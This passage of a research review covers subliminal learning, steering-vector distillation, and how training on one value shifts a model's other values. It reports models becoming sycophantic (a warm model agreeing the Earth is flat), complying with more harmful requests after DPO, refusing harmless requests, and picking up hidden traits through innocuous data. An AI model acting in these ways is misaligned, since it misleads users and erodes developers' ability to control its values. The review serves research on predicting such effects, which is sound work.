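The signal may nevertheless be fairly simple in some models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher began its reply with each number. They then made new lists by drawing each number independently at random with those frequencies. These lists kept 40 to 92% of the original effect in the small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models with a billion weights. Someone could therefore notice from a tally that a teacher's numbers were unusual, but not that the teacher preferred elephants.

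### Why the teacher and student usually need to match

The numbers mostly affect copies of the model that generated them. In tests by Cloud and colleagues, lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably change the preferences of Qwen2.5-7B, and lists from Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably change those of GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, and an OpenAI developer has said that they have the same starting weights.

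Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose that a small change Δ to the original weights produced the teacher, and let **J** be a table of how much each output changes with each weight. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about **J**Δ. If a student with the original weights takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction **J**ᵀ**J**Δ. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

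Δ · (**J**ᵀ**J**Δ) = |**J**Δ|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or in rare cases at right angles to it, whatever the inputs are about. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because Δ and **J** then describe different networks.

The theorem covers a single small training step, so it does not show how much of a trait will transfer. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, but the owl teacher had its original weights and an extra instruction. Cloud and colleagues, however, got similar results with fine-tuned teachers.

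*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) provides more evidence that the signal is specific to the model. When Hadley and Gultepe added identical random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student, the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. If meaningful associations carried the preference, such as the link between cats and the number nine because cats are said to have nine lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer.

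Abilities can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student based on the same model became better at counting letters by training on those answers. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%), although it could learn the task from direct examples.

However, the teacher and student do not always need a shared starting point. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials with small models and counted the students that ended up more likely to name the animal than any control student. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median rise in probability of 35 percentage points among those that passed. When the two had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19% passed,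 with a median rise of less than one point. In the OLMo models, sharing only the initial random weights was no better than sharing neither those weights nor the pretraining text. A strong effect usually requires the two models to have the same weights after pretraining.

### The vector behind the numbers

The theorem explains why a student moves towards its teacher, but not what it learns that makes it name owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that it learns a steering vector. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma 3 4B, and calculated two differences of means over prompts that asked for numbers:

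**v**_teacher = (original model's mean activation when told to love cats) − (its mean activation with a neutral instruction)

**v**_student = (student's mean activation) − (original model's mean activation), both with a neutral instruction.

During training, the change in the student's activations increasingly aligned with the teacher's vector. For a student trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

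Blank and colleagues intervened on both models to test whether these vectors cause the effect. When they removed **v**_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote its lists, the lists passed on almost none of the preference, even though the teacher still had its instruction. When they removed the instruction and steered with **v**_teacher instead, the numbers did pass on the preference, so this one vector could largely replace the sentences about loving cats.

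For the student, they undid only the part of the change that lay along its vector. If **h** is the student's activation, **h**₀ is the original model's activation on the same text and **v** is the student's vector scaled to length 1, the replacement is

**h** ← **h** + [(**h**₀ − **h**) · **v**] **v**.

If the student's reading along **v** is 5 and the original model's is 2, the student's reading is set to 2 and everything perpendicular to **v** stays the same. This replacement removed over half of the effect. Adding **v**_student to the original model, without fine-tuning, made it favour the animal too.

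Numbers can carry such a vector because steering has side effects. Pushing "winter" towards "beautiful" also made it kinder, and pushing a model towards cats slightly changes which numbers it writes. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves the changes to the numbers. A student that learns the vector can predict those numbers better, and also acquires the preference for cats. The side effects differ between models, which would explain why a student from another family learns nothing useful. The original model predicted the teacher's numbers better when given the cat instruction. In one check, adding the vector at a single position instead produced about 32% of that improvement.

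Blank and colleagues call the general process steering vector distillation. Students learned even random vectors from the numbers, though their behaviour did not recognizably change. When the vector had a clear meaning, their behaviour changed too. The change can go well beyond a favourite animal. After training on numbers from a teacher that had been told it was a pirate, one student introduced itself with "Aye matey, I be Captain Jack".

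Hadley and Gultepe dispute part of this account. In their experiments, students of steered teachers learned a close copy of the steering vector, but students of instructed teachers did not, even when they acquired the preference just as strongly. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe compared the students with a vector from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the shift that the instruction produced. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to train a new steering vector directly on the numbers from instructed teachers. The two groups also used different models, so a single vector may explain the effect better in some models than in others.

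### Which animals transfer

If the account is right, a preference should transfer only when its vector can change the original model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. For each one, they calculated **v**_teacher, steered the original Qwen model with it and recorded how often the model named the animal. They also trained a student on the numbers and recorded how often the student named the animal. The two rates had a correlation of 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor training ever produced the animal. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the preference did not transfer after two passes through the data, although it did after ten.

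So the original model's activations can be used to partly predict, before any student is trained, a preference that nobody can find by reading the lists. Most forecasts of emergent misalignment, by contrast, require fine-tuning a model first. A correlation of 0.75 over 16 animals leaves plenty of room for error, though similar tests on OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 supported the result.

Asking the teacher for its favourite animal may predict transfer just as well as steering success does, and it is much easier than extracting a vector. Tang and colleagues also found that steering success correlated with transfer in Pythia, but the correlation was no longer detectable once they controlled for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. The teacher's preference does not fully predict transfer either. In another experiment, they taught teachers to prefer bears by training them on documents that said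 people love bears. Moving those statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers' preference about the same but substantially reduced how much of it the students learned.

A larger problem with both methods is that a developer has to know which trait to look for. A company that buys model-written text does not know whether the model that wrote it preferred owls, for example. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that no method yet reliably predicts which traits a training process will pass on, although some researchers have begun to forecast such biases by injecting a dataset's average activations into the model before training. Gradients, which show how training would change the model, may also help. Hadley and Gultepe found that the original model's average gradients on a steered teacher's numbers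 correlated with the steering vector, whereas its activations on those numbers did not.

### When the same numbers have no effect

A forecast that is accurate for one training procedure may fail for another. Blank and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a correction to each large table of weights. The correction is the product of two thin tables, whose width is called the rank. For a square table with 3,584 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 12.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 57,000. LoRA transferred the preferences in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not.

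Transfer also depended on the optimizer, the rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights. The preference for cats transferred to Qwen with Adam, the usual choice for language models, but not with plain gradient descent. This difference remained when Blank and colleagues adjusted the learning rate so that both optimizers reached a similar training loss, meaning that the two students predicted the numbers about equally well.

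Blank and colleagues traced the difference to a few very large gradients. On a teacher's lists, the gradients contain a small but consistent component along **v**_teacher. A small fraction of the LoRA weights have much larger gradients than the rest, and plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. If one weight has a gradient of 100 and another has a steady gradient of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.0001 moves the first by 0.01 per step and the second by only 0.00001. The large gradients therefore dominate the update, and the consistent signal in the small ones has little effect. Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so both weights move at roughly the same speed.

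To check this, the researchers froze the weights with outsized gradients and used the same step size for all the others. The preference transferred without Adam, so Adam had only been needed to stop a few weights from dominating.

Later experiments suggest that neither low-rank training nor Adam is essential. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, agreed with Blank and colleagues about full fine-tuning. The share of responses naming cats was 11% at LoRA rank 2, 39% at rank 8 and 1% at rank 256. But in the same Qwen model, they found that plain gradient descent worked about as well as Adam. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result with the same settings. Tang and colleagues then transferred a preference in Pythia with plain gradient descent, using a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. They also did so under full fine-tuning. This is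 compatible with the outsized-gradient explanation, because a higher learning rate also enlarges the small steps, provided that the outsized weights do not make training unstable.

The result for full fine-tuning depended on the learning rate and the amount of data. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, chose the best learning rate for each rank and discarded models that had become incoherent. With 10,000 lists, the preference transferred at low ranks, but not at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning, whatever the learning rate. With 250,000 lists, it transferred at every LoRA rank, and full fine-tuning matched LoRA as the number of lists approached a million. In a different setup, which used DPO on selected pairs of ordinary responses, transfer was stronger at higher ranks.

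These results correct the explanation, but forecasting is still difficult. Blank and colleagues' steering test uses only the original model and the instruction, so it gives the same forecast for Adam and for plain gradient descent. In their experiments, the forecast was right for only one of them. A developer could use the test to rank the traits a model might pick up, but would need to try the planned training procedure to find out whether the model picks up any of them.

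Tests also need to match the training setup. Nief and colleagues trained a student with Qwen's usual system prompt, which names the model as Qwen. The student named cats 39% of the time with that prompt, 2.6% with an empty system prompt, and 1% with a prompt calling the model ChatGPT. Most of the learned preference depended on the LoRA corrections at the word "Qwen". A tester who left out the usual prompt could easily conclude that the student had not learned the preference. Tests that sample answers can also miss a preference that is still forming. In one of Feng's runs, the model never named cats during the first thousand steps, although its probability of doing so was already rising steadily. Similarly, the toxic persona feature rose before misalignment appeared in tests.

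### Why it takes so many lists

Feng found that high-rank students benefited less from training 40 times on the same 10,000 lists than from training twice on 25,800 different ones, even though the repeated set involved about eight times as much training. Ten thousand lists seem like a lot for passing on a preference for cats. Either a small set contains too little information about the trait, or the information is there but something obscures it.

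Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, used a simpler setup to separate these possibilities. Their teacher was a model with a known vector **t** added to its activations. The student learned its own vector from the teacher's numbers, with all its other weights fixed. This let them measure success directly, as the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

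They trained one student on the numbers sampled from the teacher, and another on the teacher's full probabilities for every possible next token in the same lists. If the teacher gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "4" a probability of 0.4, the second student gets both probabilities, while the first gets only a 7 or a 4. The second student needed only a few hundred lists to recover the vector almost exactly. The first fell well short even after tens of thousands, because the randomness of sampling obscured the information.

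Yet the first training step was nearly the same for both students, and for both it pointed well away from **t**. Chen and colleagues explain this with the Fisher matrix **F**, which measures how strongly a small push in each direction changes the model's predictions about numbers. The first step points along **Ft** instead of **t**. It exaggerates the parts of the vector that affect numbers strongly and shrinks the parts that hardly affect them, much as a photograph through a coloured filter dims some colours more than others. (**F** plays the same role here as **J**ᵀ**J** in the theorem of Cloud and colleagues.)

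Further training gradually undoes the distortion. In a direction where numbers have sensitivity λ, and with learning rate η, the student has recovered this fraction of the vector after *k* steps:

1 − (1 − ηλ)^*k*.

If ηλ is 0.1, the student recovers over 99% in 50 steps, but if ηλ is 0.001, it recovers 5% in 50 steps and 63% in 1,000. The strongest patterns also appear first in word embeddings.

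Recovering a known cause from its distorted effects is called an inverse problem, and inverse problems are sensitive to noise. To restore a weak direction, training has to amplify whatever signal it finds there, including the errors from sampling. With *N* sampled tokens, the sampling error in the gradient has a variance of about λ/*N*. Fully undoing the distortion means dividing by λ, which turns this into a variance of

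1/(*N*λ).

Estimating a direction with a hundredth of the sensitivity therefore takes a hundred times as many tokens for the same accuracy. Full probabilities have no sampling error to amplify, so a student trained on them can recover even the weak directions by training longer.

This predicts that a student learning from sampled numbers will improve for a while and then get worse, and that more data will delay the turning point. With 500 lists, the error was lowest after 100 steps, and with 8,000 it was lowest after 880. Sampling error also explains why repeating lists helps less than adding new ones, since repeated lists contain the same errors each time. New answers from the teacher to the same 500 prompts worked as well as answers to new prompts.

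The mathematics assumes that the vector is small and that the Fisher matrix stays fixed during training. Chen and colleagues have not tested it on teachers with a system prompt or students trained with LoRA, so it may not fully explain the data requirements in the original experiments. They recovered the vector with plain gradient descent, which is further evidence that Adam is not essential when the student has only one vector to learn.

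Tang and colleagues found some support in a more realistic setting. They had students continue ordinary text and trained them on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, a method that developers increasingly use in post-training. Training repeatedly on a few hundred different texts produced about 90% as much transfer as training on 20,000. Some of the transfer came directly from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which were included even when no animal appeared in the text. When the method used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing the animal names sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it. A developer who trains on a teacher's probabilities may therefore pass on an unwanted preference with far less data than the experiments with number lists suggest.

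## Training a model on one value and measuring the effect on the others

In emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, a model acquires traits that aren't described in its training examples. Developers also train models on values they want, such as honesty and warmth, usually many at once. They set these out in an alignment target, a document or list of intended behaviour, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models or OpenAI's Model Spec. If a model's values are coupled, training it on one will change how well it follows the others.

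### Warmth makes models less accurate

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied one value, warmth, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten replies. They expected the models to become less accurate, because people who want to seem warm often soften hard truths, and models learn from what people write.

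Error rates rose on all four sets of test questions, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was smallest for general trivia (4.9 points) and largest for medical questions (8.6 points). The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. When users also stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

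Any fine-tuning might make a model less accurate, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. Changes in these models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, which suggests that warmth caused most of the increase in errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except in the smallest model, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the extra errors.

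Ibrahim and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of the effect from research on human conversation, without looking at any activations, but they could not predict its size from that research. They also don't know whether different training would prevent the effect. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but nobody has yet shown that this preserves both warmth and honesty.

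### Fifteen values with the same side effect

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied 15 values, from empathy and honesty to deception and violence. For each value, they searched four public collections of paired replies for pairs in which only one reply expressed it, and used DPO to train eight models to prefer that reply. They then recorded which values the models expressed in 6,360 responses on political topics.

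Some of the side effects were easy to guess. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and models trained for justice expressed fairness. Training for empathy, honesty or legality made models refuse harmful requests more often, while training for deception or violence made them refuse less often. Much less predictably, training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence did. On average across the models, training for each of the 15 values increased expressions of empathy and validation of the user.

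If a side effect appears whichever value a model is trained on, it probably isn't caused by any one of those values. All the training pairs came from the same four collections, and Arora and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals, so a general effect of the data or the training procedure would look like a side effect of each value.

The study's tests of side effects also combined training with a system prompt that told the model to express the value. In finished assistants, the prompt accounted for most of the increase in how often they expressed it. OLMo 2's assistant expressed the intended value in 2.7% of responses with neither, 3.9% with training alone, 53.8% with the prompt alone and 56.4% with both. For finished assistants, the study is therefore better evidence about the effects of prompting for a value than about the effects of training for it.

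### A table of transfers

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, ran the most direct test of whether such effects are predictable. They started with 211 behaviours from Anthropic's constitution, kept those that a model could show in a single reply and whose opposite a model would write, and merged duplicates, which left 66 values. Most are quite specific, such as avoiding a preachy tone, giving honest feedback on creative work and engaging with dark themes in fiction. Because models refuse to write examples of extreme harm, the final set leaves out some of the values whose failure would matter most.

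The researchers worked with four base models, two from the OLMo 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with between 7 billion and 32 billion weights. They trained a separate copy for each value, in two ways:

- For DPO, they took 4,000 pairs per value from public collections of preferences, which had enough material for 49 of the values. Each base model first went through a short round of instruction training on about 20,000 examples, from which they had removed anything relevant to the 66 values.
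- For SFT, they had another Qwen model write 5,000 example replies per value, for all 66.

That makes 460 trained models. To compare the two methods, they used the 49 values that both covered.

They tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two of the values conflict. In one, a gardener who has just seen a frost warning demands a yes or no about pruning some roses and has no time to consult an expert. A confident answer would satisfy some of the values, while admitting uncertainty would satisfy others. A judge model scored how well each response followed a given value, and each value's overall score is its average across the about 340 scenarios that involve it.

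Let *a* be the score for value v₂ before a model trains on value v₁, and *a*′ the score afterwards. The transfer from v₁ to v₂ is

G(v₁, v₂) = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the score rises or stays the same,

G(v₁, v₂) = (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls.

G is the change in a score divided by the largest possible change in the same direction. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 gives −0.2. Equal rises and falls differ more in G when the starting score is near either end of the scale. From 0.9, a rise of 0.05 gives a G of 0.5, but a fall of 0.05 gives only about −0.06. The choice of formula makes little difference to the ranking of the transfers, which correlated at 0.96 or more with the rankings from three alternative formulas.

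Training worked, with an average G of 0.26 to 0.42 for the targeted value, depending on the model and method. It also moved the other values a good deal. In the 8-billion-weight Qwen model with DPO, the targeted value had an average G of 0.33, while the others moved up or down by an average of 0.18, more than half as much. The largest fall was −0.79, which means that the model lost most of its adherence to a value that the training did not target.

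These scores measure how a model prioritises values relative to each other. Every scenario sets two values in conflict, so a response that favours one will generally count against the other. The table therefore can't easily show whether a model has become worse all round, as in emergent misalignment, or better all round, as some models have after reinforcement learning on beneficial traits.

### Five ways to forecast a transfer

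Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the table without using the trained models. They turned each value into a list of numbers and used the cosine similarity between two lists as the forecast. If the lists for two values point in similar directions, training on one should help the other. They compared five ways of making the lists:

- An embedding model, a program that converts text into numbers according to its meaning, processes the one-sentence description of the value.
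- The same embedding model processes example replies that follow the value and replies that oppose it, and the researchers average the differences.
- The researchers fine-tune one copy of the base model on the replies that follow the value and another on the replies that oppose it, then subtract one set of weights from the other.
- They calculate a persona vector from the base model's activations on the same two sets of replies.
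- They calculate the gradient, which shows how DPO on these replies would push the base model's activations, without carrying out the training. This method comes from work on forecasting the effects of whole datasets.

For everything except the descriptions, the base models wrote the example replies in response to generic prompts, so the forecasts did not depend on the training data.

Forecasts based on the descriptions barely predicted the actual transfers (Spearman correlation of 0.05). Embedding examples of behaviour worked much better, and the methods that used activations (persona vectors and gradients) worked best, with correlations of up to 0.45.

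Values described in very different words may call for similar behaviour. For example, honest feedback on a bad poem and an unhedged answer to a factual question both require some bluntness, but you would probably not see this by comparing their descriptions. The name of a value can also be a poor guide to the data collected under it. When Arora and colleagues had annotators check their datasets, the annotators found empathy in only 38% of the replies labelled as empathetic, possibly because they expect it of every assistant and no longer notice it.

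Even the best possible forecast from cosine similarity would have a correlation below 1, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty might affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. To find the limit, Liu and colleagues averaged each entry in the table with the entry for the same two values in reverse, then correlated the result with the original table. The correlation was 0.89, so differences between the two directions account for only a small part of the forecast's shortfall.

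Using the exact training data did not make the effects of training much easier to predict either. When the researchers calculated persona vectors from the actual DPO pairs, the forecasts barely improved, and when they did the same with gradients, the forecasts got much worse. They suspect that the generic examples work as well as they do because the contrast between good and bad replies is sharper.

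### What a developer could do with 0.45

A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variation in the rankings. If the forecasts and the transfers both follow bell curves, the forecast will correctly order two randomly chosen pairs of values by transfer about 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a forecast from descriptions and 50% for a coin toss.

A developer who plans to train on a value could use the forecast to decide which side effects to test for first. On the same assumption, the tenth of pairs with the highest forecasts would contain about three in ten of the strongest positive transfers, compared with one in ten for a random tenth. But the other seven in ten would fall outside that group, so the forecast is not good enough to show which tests are safe to skip. It also only ranks the pairs, so a developer can't use it to tell how large a change will be, or where in the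 ranking the helpful transfers end and the harmful ones begin.

The table for one model is a much better guide to the table for another. Among models trained by the same method, the tables correlated at 0.87 to 0.94. For the 7-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions of OLMo 3, trained with DPO, the correlation was 0.93. A developer could therefore train dozens of copies of a small model, one per value, and use the results to forecast the side effects in a larger one. This takes far more computation than calculating persona vectors, but the forecast would correlate about twice as strongly with the outcome.

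A table measured with one training method might not work for another. The tables for DPO and SFT correlated at only 0.58 to 0.69, even within the same base model. The two methods used different data as well as different objectives, so the experiment can't show which caused the disagreement. Every model trained by a given method also saw the same data, so the high correlations between models may partly reflect quirks of the datasets. For instance, if the pairs for "no preachy tone" contained unusually short replies, all four models would have learned to be brief. Training on a second, independently collected set of examples for each value would show how much of a table depends on the values rather than on the particular examples.

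A forecast from persona vectors describes the model and the trait but leaves out much of the training procedure, as does the steering test for subliminal learning.

### Similar maps in different models

The persona vectors can also be used to map the values, with two values close if their vectors point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues made such a map for each combination of base model and training method and compared the distances between values across the maps. The average correlation was 0.84, so two values that are close in one model are usually close in the others. With a longer list of 266 values, the maps from a 32-billion-weight OLMo model and an 8-billion-weight Qwen model correlated at 0.82.

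This agrees with the studies of word meanings, which found similar structure in models from different companies. Some of the agreement may come from the method, because the researchers used the same instructions to bring out each value in every model. They call the evidence for a shared space preliminary.

The maps agree with one another much better than they agree with the effects of training. The arrangement of values is therefore regular, but it only partly predicts what training will do. The effects of training may depend on factors the maps leave out, such as how strongly the model already follows each value or how easily a given dataset can change this.

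*Value Entanglement* (2026) offers an explanation for why closeness might matter. It studies models that mix up different kinds of goodness, such as moral goodness, economic worth and correct grammar. The paper suggests that fine-tuning on one kind of bad behaviour may shift or reverse an axis that several kinds of value share, which would produce emergent misalignment, but it does not test this. The correlation of 0.45 gives the idea some support, since values that are close together tend to move together, but it also suggests that closeness is only part of the explanation.

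### Values that fit together

Developers train models on whole lists of values, and testing every combination is impossible. There are almost 14 million ways to choose six values from 49. Liu and colleagues therefore asked whether the map could be used to judge a list in advance. They defined the coherence of a list as the average cosine similarity between the persona vectors of its values. For six values, this is an average over 15 pairs:

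coherence = (1/15) Σ cos(**v**ᵢ, **v**ⱼ).

They chose 64 lists of six values that covered a wide range of coherence, and used DPO to train a copy of the 8-billion-weight Qwen model on each, with 2,000 pairs per value. They then tested whether the models kept to their values under pressure. In each test, they added a reply that violated the model's list, presented it as the model's own, and followed it with a user message asking to hear more. In the rose example, the added reply confidently recommends light pruning and says there is no need to consult a local expert. A model was robust if it then went back to following its values, and fragile if it kept violating them.

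Models trained on more coherent lists were more robust, with a correlation of 0.43 after adjusting for how well each model followed its list without the pressure. When coherence was calculated from the descriptions of the values, the correlation was only 0.12, which could easily be chance.

The coherent lists may have done better because harmony between values makes a character stable, or simply because their data was more concentrated. Six similar values give a model something close to 12,000 examples of a single value, whereas six unrelated ones give it 2,000 examples of each. Giving the incoherent lists more examples per value would help to separate the two explanations.

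Choosing values for coherence can also leave out ones the model needs. A list of six kinds of bluntness would be very coherent, but it would be little help to a model talking to someone in a crisis. A developer who needs both honesty and compassion can't drop one to raise the average. The measure is probably more useful for finding values that fit badly with the rest of a list, so that the developer can give them more training data and test them harder.

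### Grouping values by activations

Existing classifications mostly group model values by what their descriptions mean. Since descriptions predict so little about training, Liu and colleagues built ValueMap, which groups values by their persona vectors instead. They applied it to the 266 values from an earlier study of Claude's conversations with users. The algorithm picks four values as centres and assigns every other value to the nearest one. The researchers named the groups attunement (supporting people's relationships and emotional growth), rigor (careful reasoning and good work), stewardship (the welfare of society and third parties) and integrity (professional norms and intellectual honesty).

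If the groups are useful, training on either of two values from the same group should have similar effects on the other values. The researchers scored each classification on this by how many standard deviations it was above random groupings of the same sizes. ValueMap scored 2.61 over all the models and methods, compared with 1.62 and 0.95 for two existing classifications, but for the larger OLMo model with DPO, ValueMap and the better of the other two were practically tied.

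The boundaries between the groups are much less reliable than the distances between the values. When the researchers repeated the grouping with the Qwen model, the two sets of groups had an agreement of only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. This could happen if the values are spread fairly evenly, so that small differences between models move many values across a boundary. A developer would do better to use the distances than the four group labels.

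### Traits as adjustable weights

*Persona Cartography* (2026) starts from the five traits psychologists commonly use to describe human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In six models from three families, the researchers used LoRA to train adapters (additions to the weights) that strengthen or weaken each trait.

An adapter can be multiplied by any number and added to another. If **W**₀ stands for the original weights and Δ**W**₁ and Δ**W**₂ are the adapters for two traits, the combined model has the weights

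**W** = **W**₀ + s₁Δ**W**₁ + s₂Δ**W**₂.

Setting s₁ to 1 and s₂ to 0.5 applies the first adapter at full strength and the second at half strength. In most cases, a trait changed steadily as the researchers increased its adapter's strength, and the effects of two adapters roughly added together. A developer can therefore set s₁ and s₂ like coordinates. At moderate strengths, the models kept their scores on ability tests.

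Each adapter changed its own trait the most but still changed others, and some of these side effects mattered for safety. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening agreeableness made the model less likely to comply with disguised harmful requests but more likely to refuse harmless ones. Adding the conscientiousness adapter kept most of the benefit with far fewer unnecessary refusals. So a developer who knows the side effects of two adapters can sometimes use one to offset the other, even if neither trait can be changed alone.

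Some side effects came from the training procedure. The researchers trained a control adapter meant to leave all five traits unchanged, but with it the model apologized almost as often for mistakes it had not made as it did with the agreeableness adapter. This makes it more likely that the method also caused part of the extra validation that Arora and colleagues found after every kind of value training.

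Human personality traits may not be the best dimensions for describing a language model. The researchers therefore generated 2,500 conversations with Llama, followed each with a 72-item questionnaire, and looked for the factors that best explained the differences in the answers. They found four, which they named tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. These do not correspond neatly to the five human traits or to the groups in ValueMap, so there is no agreed set of dimensions yet. The four factors also aren't independent. An adapter trained to raise initiative and another trained to lower it both reduced epistemic caution, but if the relationship between the two traits were linear, one of the adapters should have raised it.

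## Forecasting what a training dataset will do to a model's values

Liu and colleagues trained models on one value at a time, but developers seldom do this. A single stage of post-training can use hundreds of thousands of examples, and nobody decides which values each example should express. In 2026, researchers tracked 265 values during the training of OLMo 3 7B and then tried to predict the changes from the training data.

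After each stage, they gave the model 43,960 questions, each an implicit choice between two values. A judge model compared every response with examples that ranged from strongly opposing a value to strongly favouring it, and the value that the response favoured more won the match. The researchers turned the matches into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. If two values have scores sᵢ and sⱼ, value i wins with probability

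P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

Two values with equal scores each win half of their matches against each other, and a value that scores 1 point higher than another wins about 73% of them. Like the scores in the study by Liu and colleagues, these scores measure only relative priorities.

The ranking changed most during SFT on instructions and during DPO. Reinforcement learning changed it least, probably because it used only tasks with checkable answers. The base model complied readily with harmful requests. SFT, whose data included examples written for safety, made the model safer, but DPO then made it less safe. Luxury, goal orientation and sexual freedom were among the values that rose, while age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma were among those that fell. Safety ranked fairly low in the finished model, even though its developers had curated the DPO data.

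In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with standard safety tests. They compared OLMo and Llama models before and after DPO on OLMo 3's preference data. After DPO, the models complied with more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones.

### Less safe, but harder to steer towards evil

These results seem to contradict the finding of Moskvoretskii and colleagues that DPO suppresses the evil and sycophantic traits in OLMo 3. But their measure was the effect of steering:

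Δ = (trait score with steering) − (trait score without steering).

A lower Δ means that the same steering has less effect, but the unsteered model may still express the trait as much as before, or more. For example, if DPO raised a model's unsteered sycophancy score from 10 to 20 while its steered score stayed at 60, Δ would fall from 50 to 40 even though the model had become more sycophantic.

The studies also measured different behaviour in the case of evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues defined evil as active malice, and a model that helps a user pick a neighbour's lock is dangerously compliant but not necessarily malicious. They note that models seem to represent refusal and harm along different axes, so DPO could make a model both harder to push into malice and less likely to refuse. However, they attribute the drop to preferences against harmful content in the DPO data, which is doubtful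 because Bhalla and colleagues found pairs in that data in which the preferred response complies with an unsafe request.

The measured effect of a preference dataset on sycophancy depends on the test. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 factual questions that all their models answered correctly, then objected with messages such as "That's wrong!" OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Bhalla and colleagues trained a Llama model on the same preference data and saw little change on general sycophancy tests, but the model became more likely to go along with users' speculative physics.

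A third test found a small change in the other direction. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it. They measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. On this measure, post-training as a whole made OLMo 3 7B Instruct slightly less likely to abandon the verdict.

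An average can also hide a change in which questions a model gives way on under pressure. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern in the finished model from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for verdicts that the models dropped without pressure. Using the SFT checkpoint removed 53% of the remaining error and using the DPO checkpoint removed 92%, while using checkpoints from pretraining removed at most 15%. A developer who tested the base model would therefore learn very little about which questions the finished assistant would give way on.

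### From a dataset to 265 predictions

The researchers who ranked OLMo's values set themselves a precise task. Given a model and a dataset, they had to predict how much each value's score would change, and they measured success by the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes. They compared three ways of representing a training example:

- Gradients: the direction in which training on the example would push the model's activations at a chosen layer.
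- Activations: for DPO, the activations on the preferred response minus those on the rejected one. For SFT, the activations on the dataset's response minus those on the response the model would have written itself.
- Text embeddings: differences between responses again, but calculated with a separate embedding model.

They also made a vector for each value from example responses that favoured or opposed it. If **d**ᵢ represents example i and **v** is the vector for a value, the forecast over n examples is

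predicted change = (1/n) Σ **d**ᵢ · **v**.

Two examples with readings of 0.5 and −0.1 would average to a forecast of 0.2. This number means little by itself, because a value's vector may contain something that nearly every dataset shares, such as a helpful tone. So the researchers used only the order of the 265 forecasts.

Most of the correlations were positive. The model's own activations gave the most consistent results and worked better for DPO, while text embeddings worked better for SFT. For a dataset of buggy code, the embeddings gave no useful forecast because the text looks like ordinary programming, but the activations gave a moderately accurate one.

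The methods did badly on OLMo's own SFT stages and on a public dataset of preferences for harmless responses. DPO on the preference dataset made OLMo less safe. The preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, but much less safe than the responses OLMo would have written itself. Comparing only the preferred and rejected responses leaves out the model's starting point, which determined the result in this case.

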